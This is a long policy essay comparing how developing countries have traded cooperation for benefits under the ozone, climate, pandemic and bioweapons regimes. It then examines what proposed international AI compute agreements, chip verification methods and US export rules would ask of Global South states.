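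When the parties to the Montreal Protocol met in London in June 1990, they already accounted for over 90 per cent of world production and consumption of the chemicals it controlled. China and India had little to withhold except their future growth, but that gave them enough leverage. Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme, told the meeting that two of the countries still outside represented over a third of mankind. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), he said there could be no meaningful protocol without incentives for such countries to skip CFCs as they industrialised.

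The parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund. *The London Amendment (1990)* (Ozone Secretariat, 1990) commits them to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries' compliance, on top of other aid. An incremental cost is the extra cost of complying rather than carrying on as before. If a refrigerator factory could re-equip for $2 million with CFCs or $3 million without them, the fund would cover the $1 million difference.

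The parties wrote this linkage into Article 5(5) of the treaty, under which developing countries' capacity to comply, and their actual compliance, "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial cooperation" and on the transfer of technology. On its own, this could let a government stop complying whenever it thought the funding was too low, but the next two paragraphs prevent that. A government that cannot meet its obligations must notify the treaty's secretariat that it has taken all practicable steps and that the reason is inadequate finance or technology. The parties then decide what to do at their next meeting. Until then, nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against that country.

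A country with a complaint therefore gets temporary protection, but the members decide together whether the complaint is justified. Brazil, by contrast, decides for itself whether the nuclear powers have "advanced" far enough on disarmament.

The parties also shared control of the money. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8*, they set up an executive committee of seven developing countries and seven others. If the parties cannot reach consensus on the fund, they need a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest, so neither group can outvote the other. Brazil and Egypt, which both sat on the first committee, had joined the ozone treaty before the fund existed.

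Donors also set conditions. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, offered at least $9 million for the first three years, and $15 million if other major consumers joined. India's delegate then said that the original protocol had discriminated against developing countries but that the amended text met many of their concerns, and she promised to recommend it to her government. China's delegate made a similar promise. At a meeting in June 1991, China announced that it would join and the parties raised the interim fund to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament. India joined in 1992.

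The fund may not be the only reason the two countries joined. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from the start of 1990, and exports to them from 1993, so staying out was becoming expensive. But when the London meeting opened, the import ban had been in force for six months and neither country had joined. Both joined before the fund had paid for much, apparently because they trusted an institution they would help run.

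India had reason to regret this at first. Down To Earth complained in *The phase continues* (1995) that the fund had provided just over $10 million, when it was expected to give India $2 billion. But the fund did deliver in the longer run. According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, donors had pledged $5.14 billion by 2025 and the fund had paid out $3.90 billion. It has approved more than 10,000 projects in 144 countries. Developing countries have completely stopped using CFCs, and the world has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

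The parties still argue about the amount. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new money. The treaty's expert panel had estimated needs of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought the $695 million too small. The rest of that money was left over from earlier years, so donors aren't solely to blame for slow spending. In its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already criticised the fund for leaving so much of its budget unspent.

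Money also did not settle every disagreement. In 2016 the parties met in Kigali to limit hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes for CFCs that warm the climate. China and India had always bargained together under the protocol, but this time China accepted an earlier schedule and India held out for a later one, which nine other countries also adopted. *Growing Apart* (Yang 2023) attributes the split to differences in industry and political institutions. China's manufacturers exported much of their output and had to prepare for foreign rules, while India's sold mostly at home. As with the Additional Protocol, countries with the same complaint about rich ones behaved differently because they had different industries to protect.

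Donors were careful not to set a precedent, and the parties stated in the decision creating the fund that it was without prejudice to arrangements on other environmental issues. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the fund and the rules on technology transfer with much of the treaty's success but, as the title indicates, doubts that others can copy it. One obvious difficulty is cost, since a few billion dollars over three decades was enough to replace a small group of chemicals but would not go far towards replacing coal and oil.

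### The hundred billion dollars

Two years after London, governments put a similar clause in the UN climate convention. Under Article 4(7), the extent to which developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on the effective implementation by developed country Parties" of their own commitments on finance and technology. But the climate convention has no procedure like the ozone treaty's for complaints about missing money. It also sets no sum, although rich countries promised to meet agreed incremental costs.

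For many years developing countries declined to accept binding limits on their emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set such limits only for industrialised countries. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires every party to submit a national plan, but many poorer countries have made part of their target conditional on receiving finance.

Rich countries made the best-known promise at the Copenhagen summit in 2009, when they pledged to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 for developing countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which tracks the total for the rich countries, put it at $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021. The total passed the target two years late, reaching $115.9 billion in 2022.

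The two sides had never agreed what counted towards this promise, which made it harder to check than it looks. On the OECD's figures, rich countries eventually kept it. But most of the public money came as loans, and a loan of $100 million adds $100 million to the total even if the borrower repays all of it with interest. The total also included private investment that governments claimed to have attracted. The charity Oxfam estimated that the real value of the support in 2020 was at most $24.5 billion, less than a third of the official figure.

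No donor owed a particular share of the $100 billion, so each could say that it had done its part and that others had not. Third World Network, an advocacy group, reports that in 2022 developed countries wanted a decision to highlight the private sector's role in missing the target. Developing countries answered that the duty to mobilise the money belonged to developed countries. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, a scale sets each donor's contribution, so everyone can see who has not paid.

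In 2024 the parties set a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, and the same difficulty returned. The Wuppertal Institut's *COP30 Report*, which covers the November 2025 climate conference in Belém, Brazil, describes the challenge of holding developed countries to their share while budgets are tight. Before the conference, governments and groups proposed eight additional agenda items, including one on developed countries' duty to provide finance. Brazil, which presided, moved the finance item and three others into separate consultations so that the main talks could start, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025年ベレン気候変動会議のサマリー* (2026). According to C2ES, an American research group, the United States sent no delegation, for the first time since governments adopted the convention.

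Smaller funds have similar trouble. Climate Funds Update (2026) reports that donors have pledged $817 million to a fund for countries that suffer climate damage, but new pledges in 2025 were only $16 million. The Green Climate Fund, the largest fund under the convention, has begun looking for ways to stretch its existing money. IIED's *Putting pledges into practice* reports that developing countries worry this could mean higher interest rates and shorter loans.

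Rich countries also object to the list of countries that must pay, which dates from 1992 and leaves out China, now the largest emitter, and the wealthy Gulf states. Their objection to a list that never changes is reasonable, but it doesn't excuse the countries on the list from doing what they promised.

Withholding has probably increased climate funding, since rich countries made the Copenhagen pledge partly to win developing countries' cooperation. But a poor country that delays cutting emissions also harms itself, and most emit too little for their cuts to influence a donor. The large emitters among them have more leverage but need the money less.

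### Indonesia's virus samples

Indonesia had accepted the Additional Protocol without waiting for disarmament, but in 2007 it refused to share something that other governments wanted much more.

For decades, countries had sent samples of influenza viruses to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories used the samples to track the disease and choose strains for vaccines, and passed strains on to manufacturers free of charge. Indonesia then had the most human deaths from H5N1 bird flu. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had developed a trial vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia would have to buy the vaccine at the market price, and might not be able to get any. The government stopped sending H5N1 samples to the laboratories and said it would resume when the terms were fairer. It shared only a few over the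 next several years.

Critics made the serious objection that Indonesia was endangering everyone, including its own people, because without its samples scientists could not tell whether the virus was becoming easier to catch. But the old system required countries to share samples and gave them no claim on the resulting vaccines, and requests had not changed that. During the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine through advance contracts, which made Indonesia's complaint harder to dismiss.

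The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Under it, countries should promptly share viruses with pandemic potential. Companies that receive the viruses sign a contract with the WHO and choose from a list of commitments, such as donating part of their vaccine production during a pandemic or reserving part of it at affordable prices. Manufacturers that use the WHO's laboratory network also pay about half its running costs, a contribution set at $28 million a year from 2012.

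Indonesia obtained written terms four years after it stopped sharing virus samples, and poorer countries soon received some of the money through WHO programmes for laboratories and disease surveillance. The larger benefit remains untested, because the vaccine commitments take effect only in an influenza pandemic and there has not been one since the framework was adopted. But the WHO does have signed contracts with particular companies, which most countries lacked in 2009.

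### The unfinished pandemic annex

The influenza framework does not cover other diseases. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists around the world used shared genetic sequences to develop vaccines quickly, and rich countries then bought most of the first doses. When talks on a new treaty began, developing countries were determined to settle the terms for sharing in advance.

The WHO records that its governing body, the World Health Assembly, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Governments left the hardest part for an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under the planned system, countries would rapidly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences in return for quicker and fairer access to vaccines, tests and treatments. The agreement already sets a target that, in a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their production available to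 the WHO as they produce it, at least half as a donation and the rest at affordable prices.

The Pandemic Agreement does not open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex. Developing countries therefore don't have to accept a duty to share now and hope that the vaccines follow. Non-nuclear states accepted their obligations first in 1968 and hoped that disarmament would follow. The drawback of waiting for the annex is that this delays the whole treaty, including parts that nobody disputes.

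Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex in time for the Assembly of May 2026 but did not. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that they did not reach consensus on several basic points at their September meeting, though delegates saw their positions converging. They were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and sequence databases would take part, and whether to leave out influenza viruses, which already have their own framework. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

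Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat, joined the leadership of the talks in early November. After two more weeks of negotiation, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes said that members had made considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). Members now aim to submit the annex to the Assembly in May 2027 (the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)), so as of December 2026 nobody owes samples or vaccines under it.

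Sequence databases are a difficult issue because they reduce developing countries' leverage. In 2007 a laboratory needed physical samples of Indonesia's virus, but today a company can begin designing a vaccine from a genetic sequence. Once a scientist posts that sequence in an open database, the country it came from can no longer withhold it. Developing countries have therefore pressed for rules on who may use the data. The American withdrawal from the WHO weakens their position further, since several of the largest vaccine makers are American.

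### Inspections and cooperation on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons. It binds 189 countries but has no independent body to inspect them (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). In Article X, which resembles Article IV of the NPT, the parties promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful biology.

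From 1995 to 2001 the parties negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and allowed visits to them. Iran, Pakistan and other non-aligned states wanted it to include stronger commitments on Article X. They also argued that states accepting inspections should no longer face the export controls of the Australia Group, an informal group of mostly Western countries that restricts sales of materials useful for chemical and biological weapons. The group's members refused to give up these controls.

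In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, saying that the inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger companies' secrets and its own biodefence work. It also said that the protocol might weaken export controls. The complaint about industrial secrets was similar to Brazil's at Resende, but it came from a rich country. Non-aligned states could not gain much by accepting inspections only in return for technology, because the United States did not want the inspections.

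The Non-Aligned Movement still calls for a binding agreement that covers verification and cooperation together. In 2022 the parties created a working group to discuss verification, cooperation and other ways to strengthen the convention. They also planned one mechanism to support cooperation and another to review scientific developments. Pairing these mechanisms gave each side something it wanted. The group came close to agreement in December 2024 but did not reach the consensus it needed.

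The United States may be changing its position on verification. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead work on an AI system to verify the convention. But diplomacy has still not produced an inspection system. On 7 December 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged the working group in Geneva to step up controls and warned that AI could greatly increase the danger (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*).

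### What separates success from deadlock

| Case | Promise | Who pays | What refusal withholds | Who delivers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Agreed extra costs | Rich parties, on a fixed scale | Limits on future CFC use | One fund | China and India joined by 1992 |
| Climate | $100 billion a year, with no agreed way to count it | About two dozen rich countries, without individual shares | Emission cuts | Many funds, banks and ministries | Target met two years late, distrust remains |
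| Influenza | Vaccine commitments and yearly payments | Companies under contract | Virus samples | WHO | Framework in 2011, vaccines untested |
| Pandemic Agreement | 20 per cent of production, with terms unfinished | Participating manufacturers | Samples and sequences | WHO, once the annex applies | Annex due in May 2027 |
| Biological weapons | Technical cooperation of no fixed amount | Nobody in particular | Consent to inspections | No dedicated body | No inspections |

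States can tell whether a promise has been kept only if it is measurable, and a large round number isn't enough to make it so. The ozone fund committed donors to covering particular costs of projects that a committee examined. The climate negotiators' figure was larger, but they still disagree about whether rich countries provided it.

It also helps when there are few payers and each knows what it owes. About the same group of rich countries finances both the ozone fund and climate action, so the number of payers alone can't explain why the ozone fund works better. The difference is that the ozone treaty sets each country's share. Influenza vaccine makers are few enough for the WHO to sign contracts with them individually.

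None of this matters much if the other side can do without what is being withheld. European and American officials badly wanted Indonesia's viruses and China's restraint over CFCs. The United States did not want an inspection protocol for biological weapons, and a more precise offer of cooperation would not have changed that. In the earlier bargaining model, withholding a good that the other side needs raises the chance that it delivers what it promised.

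A government can more easily accept obligations before it has received all the promised benefits if an institution exists to pay for them. China and India could join the ozone treaty early because its fund had a budget and developing countries held half the seats on the committee that spent it. Without such a body, a government has to rely on each donor to decide again every year whether to pay.

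Five cases are too few to show whether all these conditions are necessary, and the ozone treaty had other advantages, including trade restrictions on countries outside it and affordable substitutes. Disarmament clearly meets only one of the conditions, that few states made the promise. Just five nuclear powers made it, and no institution can disarm on their behalf.

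## What would an AI agreement ask of states without frontier AI, and offer them?

No international agreement yet limits how much computing power a country may use to train AI, but researchers have drafted several. Most would control compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that most of their measures are variants of the same few approaches.

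AI chips are easier to regulate than data or algorithms, which are easy to copy and hide. The chips are expensive physical objects, and developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) need thousands of them. Few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory used alongside them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

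Verifiers can count chips much as IAEA inspectors count nuclear material. But while an inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, a chip that trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that answered customers' questions. After finding the chips, verifiers would also have to learn how their owners used them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into checking that declared uses of compute follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Nuclear inspectors make the same distinction, calling the first correctness and the second completeness. A government could open its declared data centres to inspectors but refuse a search for hidden ones, which is roughly Brazil's position on uranium.

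### Finding the chips

The simplest tool is a register of each chip's serial number, owner and location, starting at the factory. Much of the information already exists. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal which building it is in.

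A location check tests whether a chip is at its registered location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Kuala Lumpur could use this check to show that a chip was not in China.

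Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate ten methods that American officials could introduce within about a year, and consider this one highly effective and not invasive. They estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A rough version already works on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own. The method can't detect chips in a warehouse or on a ship, and a cheat could manipulate the delays or take over a server. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

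Data-centre operators would declare their chips, and inspectors would visit to check the serial numbers against the register. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes such visits as deployable now, but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. Inspectors could also be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas with the right stickers. Live video would cost less than a visit, but AI can now generate a convincing fake image of a server room.

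Hidden data centres are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can usually spot a facility with 10,000 H100 chips, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but none below. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records help identify large sites, although a steady 10-megawatt load could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill.

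### Checking what the chips did

Many proposals set limits in FLOP, the number of individual calculations in a training run. The most detailed draft treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>.

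An H100 performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, a realistic rate for training, would take about 79 years to reach the banned amount of computation. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would take about 29 days. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft allows outside monitored sites, would take about five years.

Verifiers could therefore ask data centres to record their computing work in chip-hours. A site that runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. At the same rate, a forbidden run takes about 694,000, so verifiers could rule one out only if the operator accounted for more than 90 per cent of its chips' time. To check the records, verifiers would rerun parts of the declared work and compare the results. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

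Other checks measure the chips from outside. Devices on the cables between chips could record the data they exchange, and power meters could help show whether the declared work accounts for all the work done. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's chips and the outside world. This would give verifiers raw evidence of what the chips did, but they would still have to analyse it. Scher and Thiergart favour the cruder measure of restricting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could still send text to users but could not exchange the much larger volumes of data needed to join a big training run.

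Most of this is not ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to find ways around technical checks until research on those checks has progressed substantially. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start much sooner, but they depend on people being willing to talk.

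Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about acting early, because inspectors with enough physical access can often make up for missing technology. That is less reassuring for a government that dislikes inspections, since a country that joined early would have to accept more intrusion than one that waited. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to chips, and would rely on it less as automatic checks improved.

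### Who would bear each obligation

| Obligation | Who bears most of it now | What it asks of a state without frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Host inspectors | Countries with large data centres | Admit foreign inspectors to public and private sites |
| Report chips | Chip owners and importers | Keep a register and share it |
| Cap training | Leading AI companies | Give up training large models of its own |
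| Refuse transfers | Chipmaking and re-exporting countries | Stop sales to states outside the agreement |
| Police companies | Countries with cloud providers | Identify customers and punish violations |
| Restrict research | Universities and AI companies | Forbid some work on algorithms |

Koopmanschap and Barten count on-site inspectors in seven of the eight proposals and a register of chip locations in seven. Four would require an authority to approve large training runs in advance, and three would control exports of AI chips. Half of the eight are studies of verification rather than complete agreements, so these numbers partly reflect what researchers chose to write about. But the most common demands would apply to whoever hosts the chips, including countries that have never trained a frontier model.

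A training cap would restrict states without frontier AI very little at first. In the draft treaty it would also bind the United States and China, which makes it fairer on paper than the NPT. The difference is smaller in practice because the ban covers only new training. Existing AI systems could stay in use, so the leading countries would keep what they had already trained, while latecomers could not train an equivalent. Two models that the draft uses for comparison, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took four to five times the permitted amount of compute to train. Anyone can download both, so latecomers would still have AI, but they would depend on models made in other countries.

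Brazil's other two objections to nuclear rules could also apply to an AI agreement. The United States and China would be the initial members of the executive council that governs the agreement, and other states with significant power or leverage over AI could join. The research restrictions would cover even countries without chips, because a university needs only a few researchers to work on algorithms.

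### What these states could withhold

The most important factories in the supply chain for frontier AI chips are in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands. Malaysia tests and packages many of the world's ordinary chips, but TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips need. A Global South government therefore could not do much to obstruct an agreement by threatening the supply chain.

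An agreement would depend more on countries that host data centres, because foreign inspectors can't enter without the government's consent. The Gulf states, India, Malaysia and Brazil all have large data centres or plans for them. Their position is still weaker than Brazil's was at Resende, where Brazil had its own centrifuges. These states import their AI chips and will need to replace them within a few years, so a host that refuses inspectors risks losing access to the next generation of chips.

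Export controls further weaken the bargaining position of states without frontier AI. Scher and Thiergart note that the controls concentrate AI chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. A state that could not buy many chips has few to place under inspection, and so has little to offer in return for access to more.

How many states an agreement needs depends largely on where negotiators set the computing limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, only some of which hold AI chips. At 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000. If an agreement covered only the largest sites, a few governments could make it work. The draft treaty's limit of sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would cover universities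 and small companies in many developing countries.

The limit will probably have to fall over time. Developers can reach the same capability with less compute as algorithms improve, and they are learning to spread a training run across several sites. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that verifiers will have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. As a result, governments with little to withhold today could become more important.

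Verifiers would want help even from a country with hardly any AI chips. They can photograph it from space without permission, but they need its consent to fly over it and its utilities' cooperation to look for suspicious electricity use. They would also want customs records of what has crossed its border. A government could refuse all of this and lose little, and a developer trying to evade the limits might be drawn to a country that refused.

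Most developing countries have only their votes and legitimacy left to bargain with. Their votes would count if states negotiated the agreement at the UN, but much less in a coalition that Washington and Beijing had already formed. Scher and colleagues expect such a coalition to attract nearly all other states. If they are right, each small state would have little reason to think its own refusal to join mattered. Small members of the Non-Aligned Movement face the same problem.

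### What the proposals offer

Researchers have worked out the obligations in far more detail than the benefits. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to encourage them to join, and turning to economic sanctions if that fails. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists incentives, auditing and verification among the processes a treaty would need.

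*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways to give members of a proposed American-led partnership access to models. Users in a member state could send requests to a model that runs elsewhere, or a licensed organisation in that state could receive a copy of the model and run it locally. Remote access is cheaper to provide, but the provider can cut it off at any time. A local copy is a much more secure benefit for the recipient. Because it is also harder to take back if the recipient breaks the rules, suppliers will be reluctant to hand one over.

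That proposal gives two reasons for sharing more widely, though it was not mainly about the Global South. The first is moral, and the second is that sharing can be part of a bargain, as in environmental treaties. In those treaties, poorer countries provide something that richer ones want, such as genetic resources or better biosafety, and receive benefits in return. Rich countries have a reason to pay to prevent AI misuse in poor countries, because it could harm people in rich countries too.

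Compute is more expensive to share. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing centres with an explicit mandate to serve developing countries, and recommends that development banks and donors help pay for access. It also calls for contracts and open standards that let users move their work elsewhere, so that they do not become dependent on a few large companies. Its proposals are modelled partly on American, European and Japanese public facilities and on newer international networks.

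Harack and colleagues think states could verify a pooled facility today, because its members can see how it uses their contributions. Giving chips to another country is riskier for the donor, which has to judge whether it can tolerate the chips being misused. The same applies to training and technical knowledge, which a donor can't recover at all.

None of this yet amounts to a promise like the ozone fund's. A recommendation does not bind any donor, and without an agreement no country owes a fixed share of compute or money, so nobody can compare payments with pledges as the parties do every few years for the ozone fund. If negotiators copied that fund and covered "agreed incremental costs", they could estimate the cost of inspections and location checks fairly easily, but it would be much harder to estimate the value of the AI industry that a country might have built without the restrictions.

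Delivery of promised computing time might at least be easy to check. Baker and colleagues include benefit-sharing among the rules that compute verification could support. The records that show how a data centre used its chip-hours could also show whether researchers in Kenya or Bolivia received the hours they were promised.

### Terms that come with the chips

The United States can set conditions for buying AI chips without a treaty, as nuclear suppliers can for reactors, because so many of the chips depend on American designs and technology. Since 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced chips to China and gradually extended its rules to other countries through which China might obtain them.

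The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to a worldwide exchange. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it was meant to give destinations access to the most advanced American models and large clusters of chips if they accepted certain security measures. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

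Doubts then arose about which controls remained in force. In May 2026 Quartz (2026) reported on whether Chinese AI companies had obtained advanced Nvidia chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In guidance dated 31 May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which runs the controls, said that sales to companies headquartered in China had needed a licence all along, wherever the buyer was.

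American rules also did not stop foreign data centres from renting Chinese companies access to chips over the internet. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 BIS opinion. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule intended to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping chips.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the government published it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s. The rule also covers later transfers inside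 the host country and changes in how an owner uses the chips, even if the owner took no part in the original sale. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because buyers there might divert them. It exempts qualifying customers with headquarters in the United States, as long as the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company in São Paulo could therefore receive chips on easier terms than a Brazilian company in the same city.

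*EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the change could affect a supercomputer that Brazil's federal government plans to buy, as well as private data centres that it has encouraged through its Redata programme. Washington can still approve any sale, but it decides by its own security criteria. The rule also covers chips made outside the United States, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026), which reported on 17 November that the Brazilian government was assessing the effects. Brazil had no veto over the rule, although it has one in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its formal opportunity to object is a 60-day public comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027.

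The government could attach verification to sales in the same way. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that American officials pick chips at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send the chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner in Malaysia could not do that if its chips had gone to China. The two propose starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Foreign data centres with a special American authorisation already have to keep inventories and report twice a year. Owners accept such duties when they buy the chips, and their governments don't have to sign anything.

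This power has limits. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would be enough. American law applies to foreign companies that resell chips, but tracing those chips may require access to company records and visits to data centres abroad, and neither is practical without help from the host government. The United States can stop selling chips to Brazil or Malaysia, but it needs their cooperation to find out what has happened to the chips already there.

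## Are Global South governments already tying AI rules to benefits?

Washington needs host governments' help to trace AI chips, and they could refuse until they receive something in return. So far, Global South governments have mostly asked for technology and money and objected to how others are making the rules. None of their best-known statements from 2025 and 2026 goes as far as Brazil did in 2008, when it said it would accept no additions to the NPT unless the nuclear powers advanced towards disarmament.

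Brazil named an obligation, refused it and set a condition. A government is withholding only if it does all three. If it asks for computing power but doesn't say what it will refuse until it gets it, it is requesting benefits. If it complains that a few rich countries are making the rules, it is objecting to unequal rules. Donors can answer a request with money, and negotiators can answer an objection by letting more countries help write the text, but a government that is withholding wants to see the benefit before it accepts the obligation.

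### What the BRICS leaders agreed in 2025

The most detailed joint text is the BRICS leaders' statement on AI governance, from their July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro. BRICS began as a group of large emerging economies (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) and has since admitted Egypt, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and others. The summit's main declaration welcomed Indonesia as a member (BRICS, 2025).

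In much of the AI statement, the leaders ask for benefits. They want easier access to AI technology and "critical components", which presumably include chips. They also want fewer financial barriers to AI research, especially in poorer countries, and they want development banks to help close infrastructure gaps. They don't specify a sum, a donor or a date.

The leaders also object to unequal rules. They say all countries have "the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI", which recalls the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the NPT. They want each government to write its own regulations, and the UN to be at the centre of international ones. They warn against standards that become "barriers to market entry" for developing economies. Brazil and Egypt made a similar complaint about nuclear suppliers who wanted to make the Additional Protocol a condition of trade.

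One paragraph deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The leaders want AGI research to be ethical and to speed up growth in developing economies. They fear that if only "a few actors" controlled AGI, it could worsen inequality and create new kinds of dependence. They could therefore object to a training cap that let the leading companies keep their existing models, though they don't say they would reject a cap.

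These governments also support some outside checks. They call for independent audits to protect people from biased AI systems, and they favour open-source development partly because it lets outsiders examine models. Such audits are easy for them to support because they would mostly apply to other countries' products. The Non-Aligned Movement was in a similar position when it asked for IAEA safeguards at all of the nuclear powers' facilities.

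The leaders call their text a set of guidelines, limit it to non-military AI and say they are open to revising it. The text contains no new obligations that their governments could refuse, and the leaders don't demand anything in return for accepting future ones.

### What governments said at the UN in 2026

UN members had already made some general promises about AI. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions without a vote. The United States led one, on safe and trustworthy AI, and China led the other, on helping poorer countries acquire skills and infrastructure (capacity-building). That September UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a framework for cooperation on digital technology.

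The compact included a commitment to hold a global dialogue on AI, which the General Assembly later set up, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

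UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw agreement emerging in four areas: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries in their ability to build and govern it, human rights, and the need for international cooperation. The co-chairs called sustained investment and access to technology "essential" to closing the divides, but did not specify who should pay. None of the four areas covered inspecting data centres or limiting AI training.

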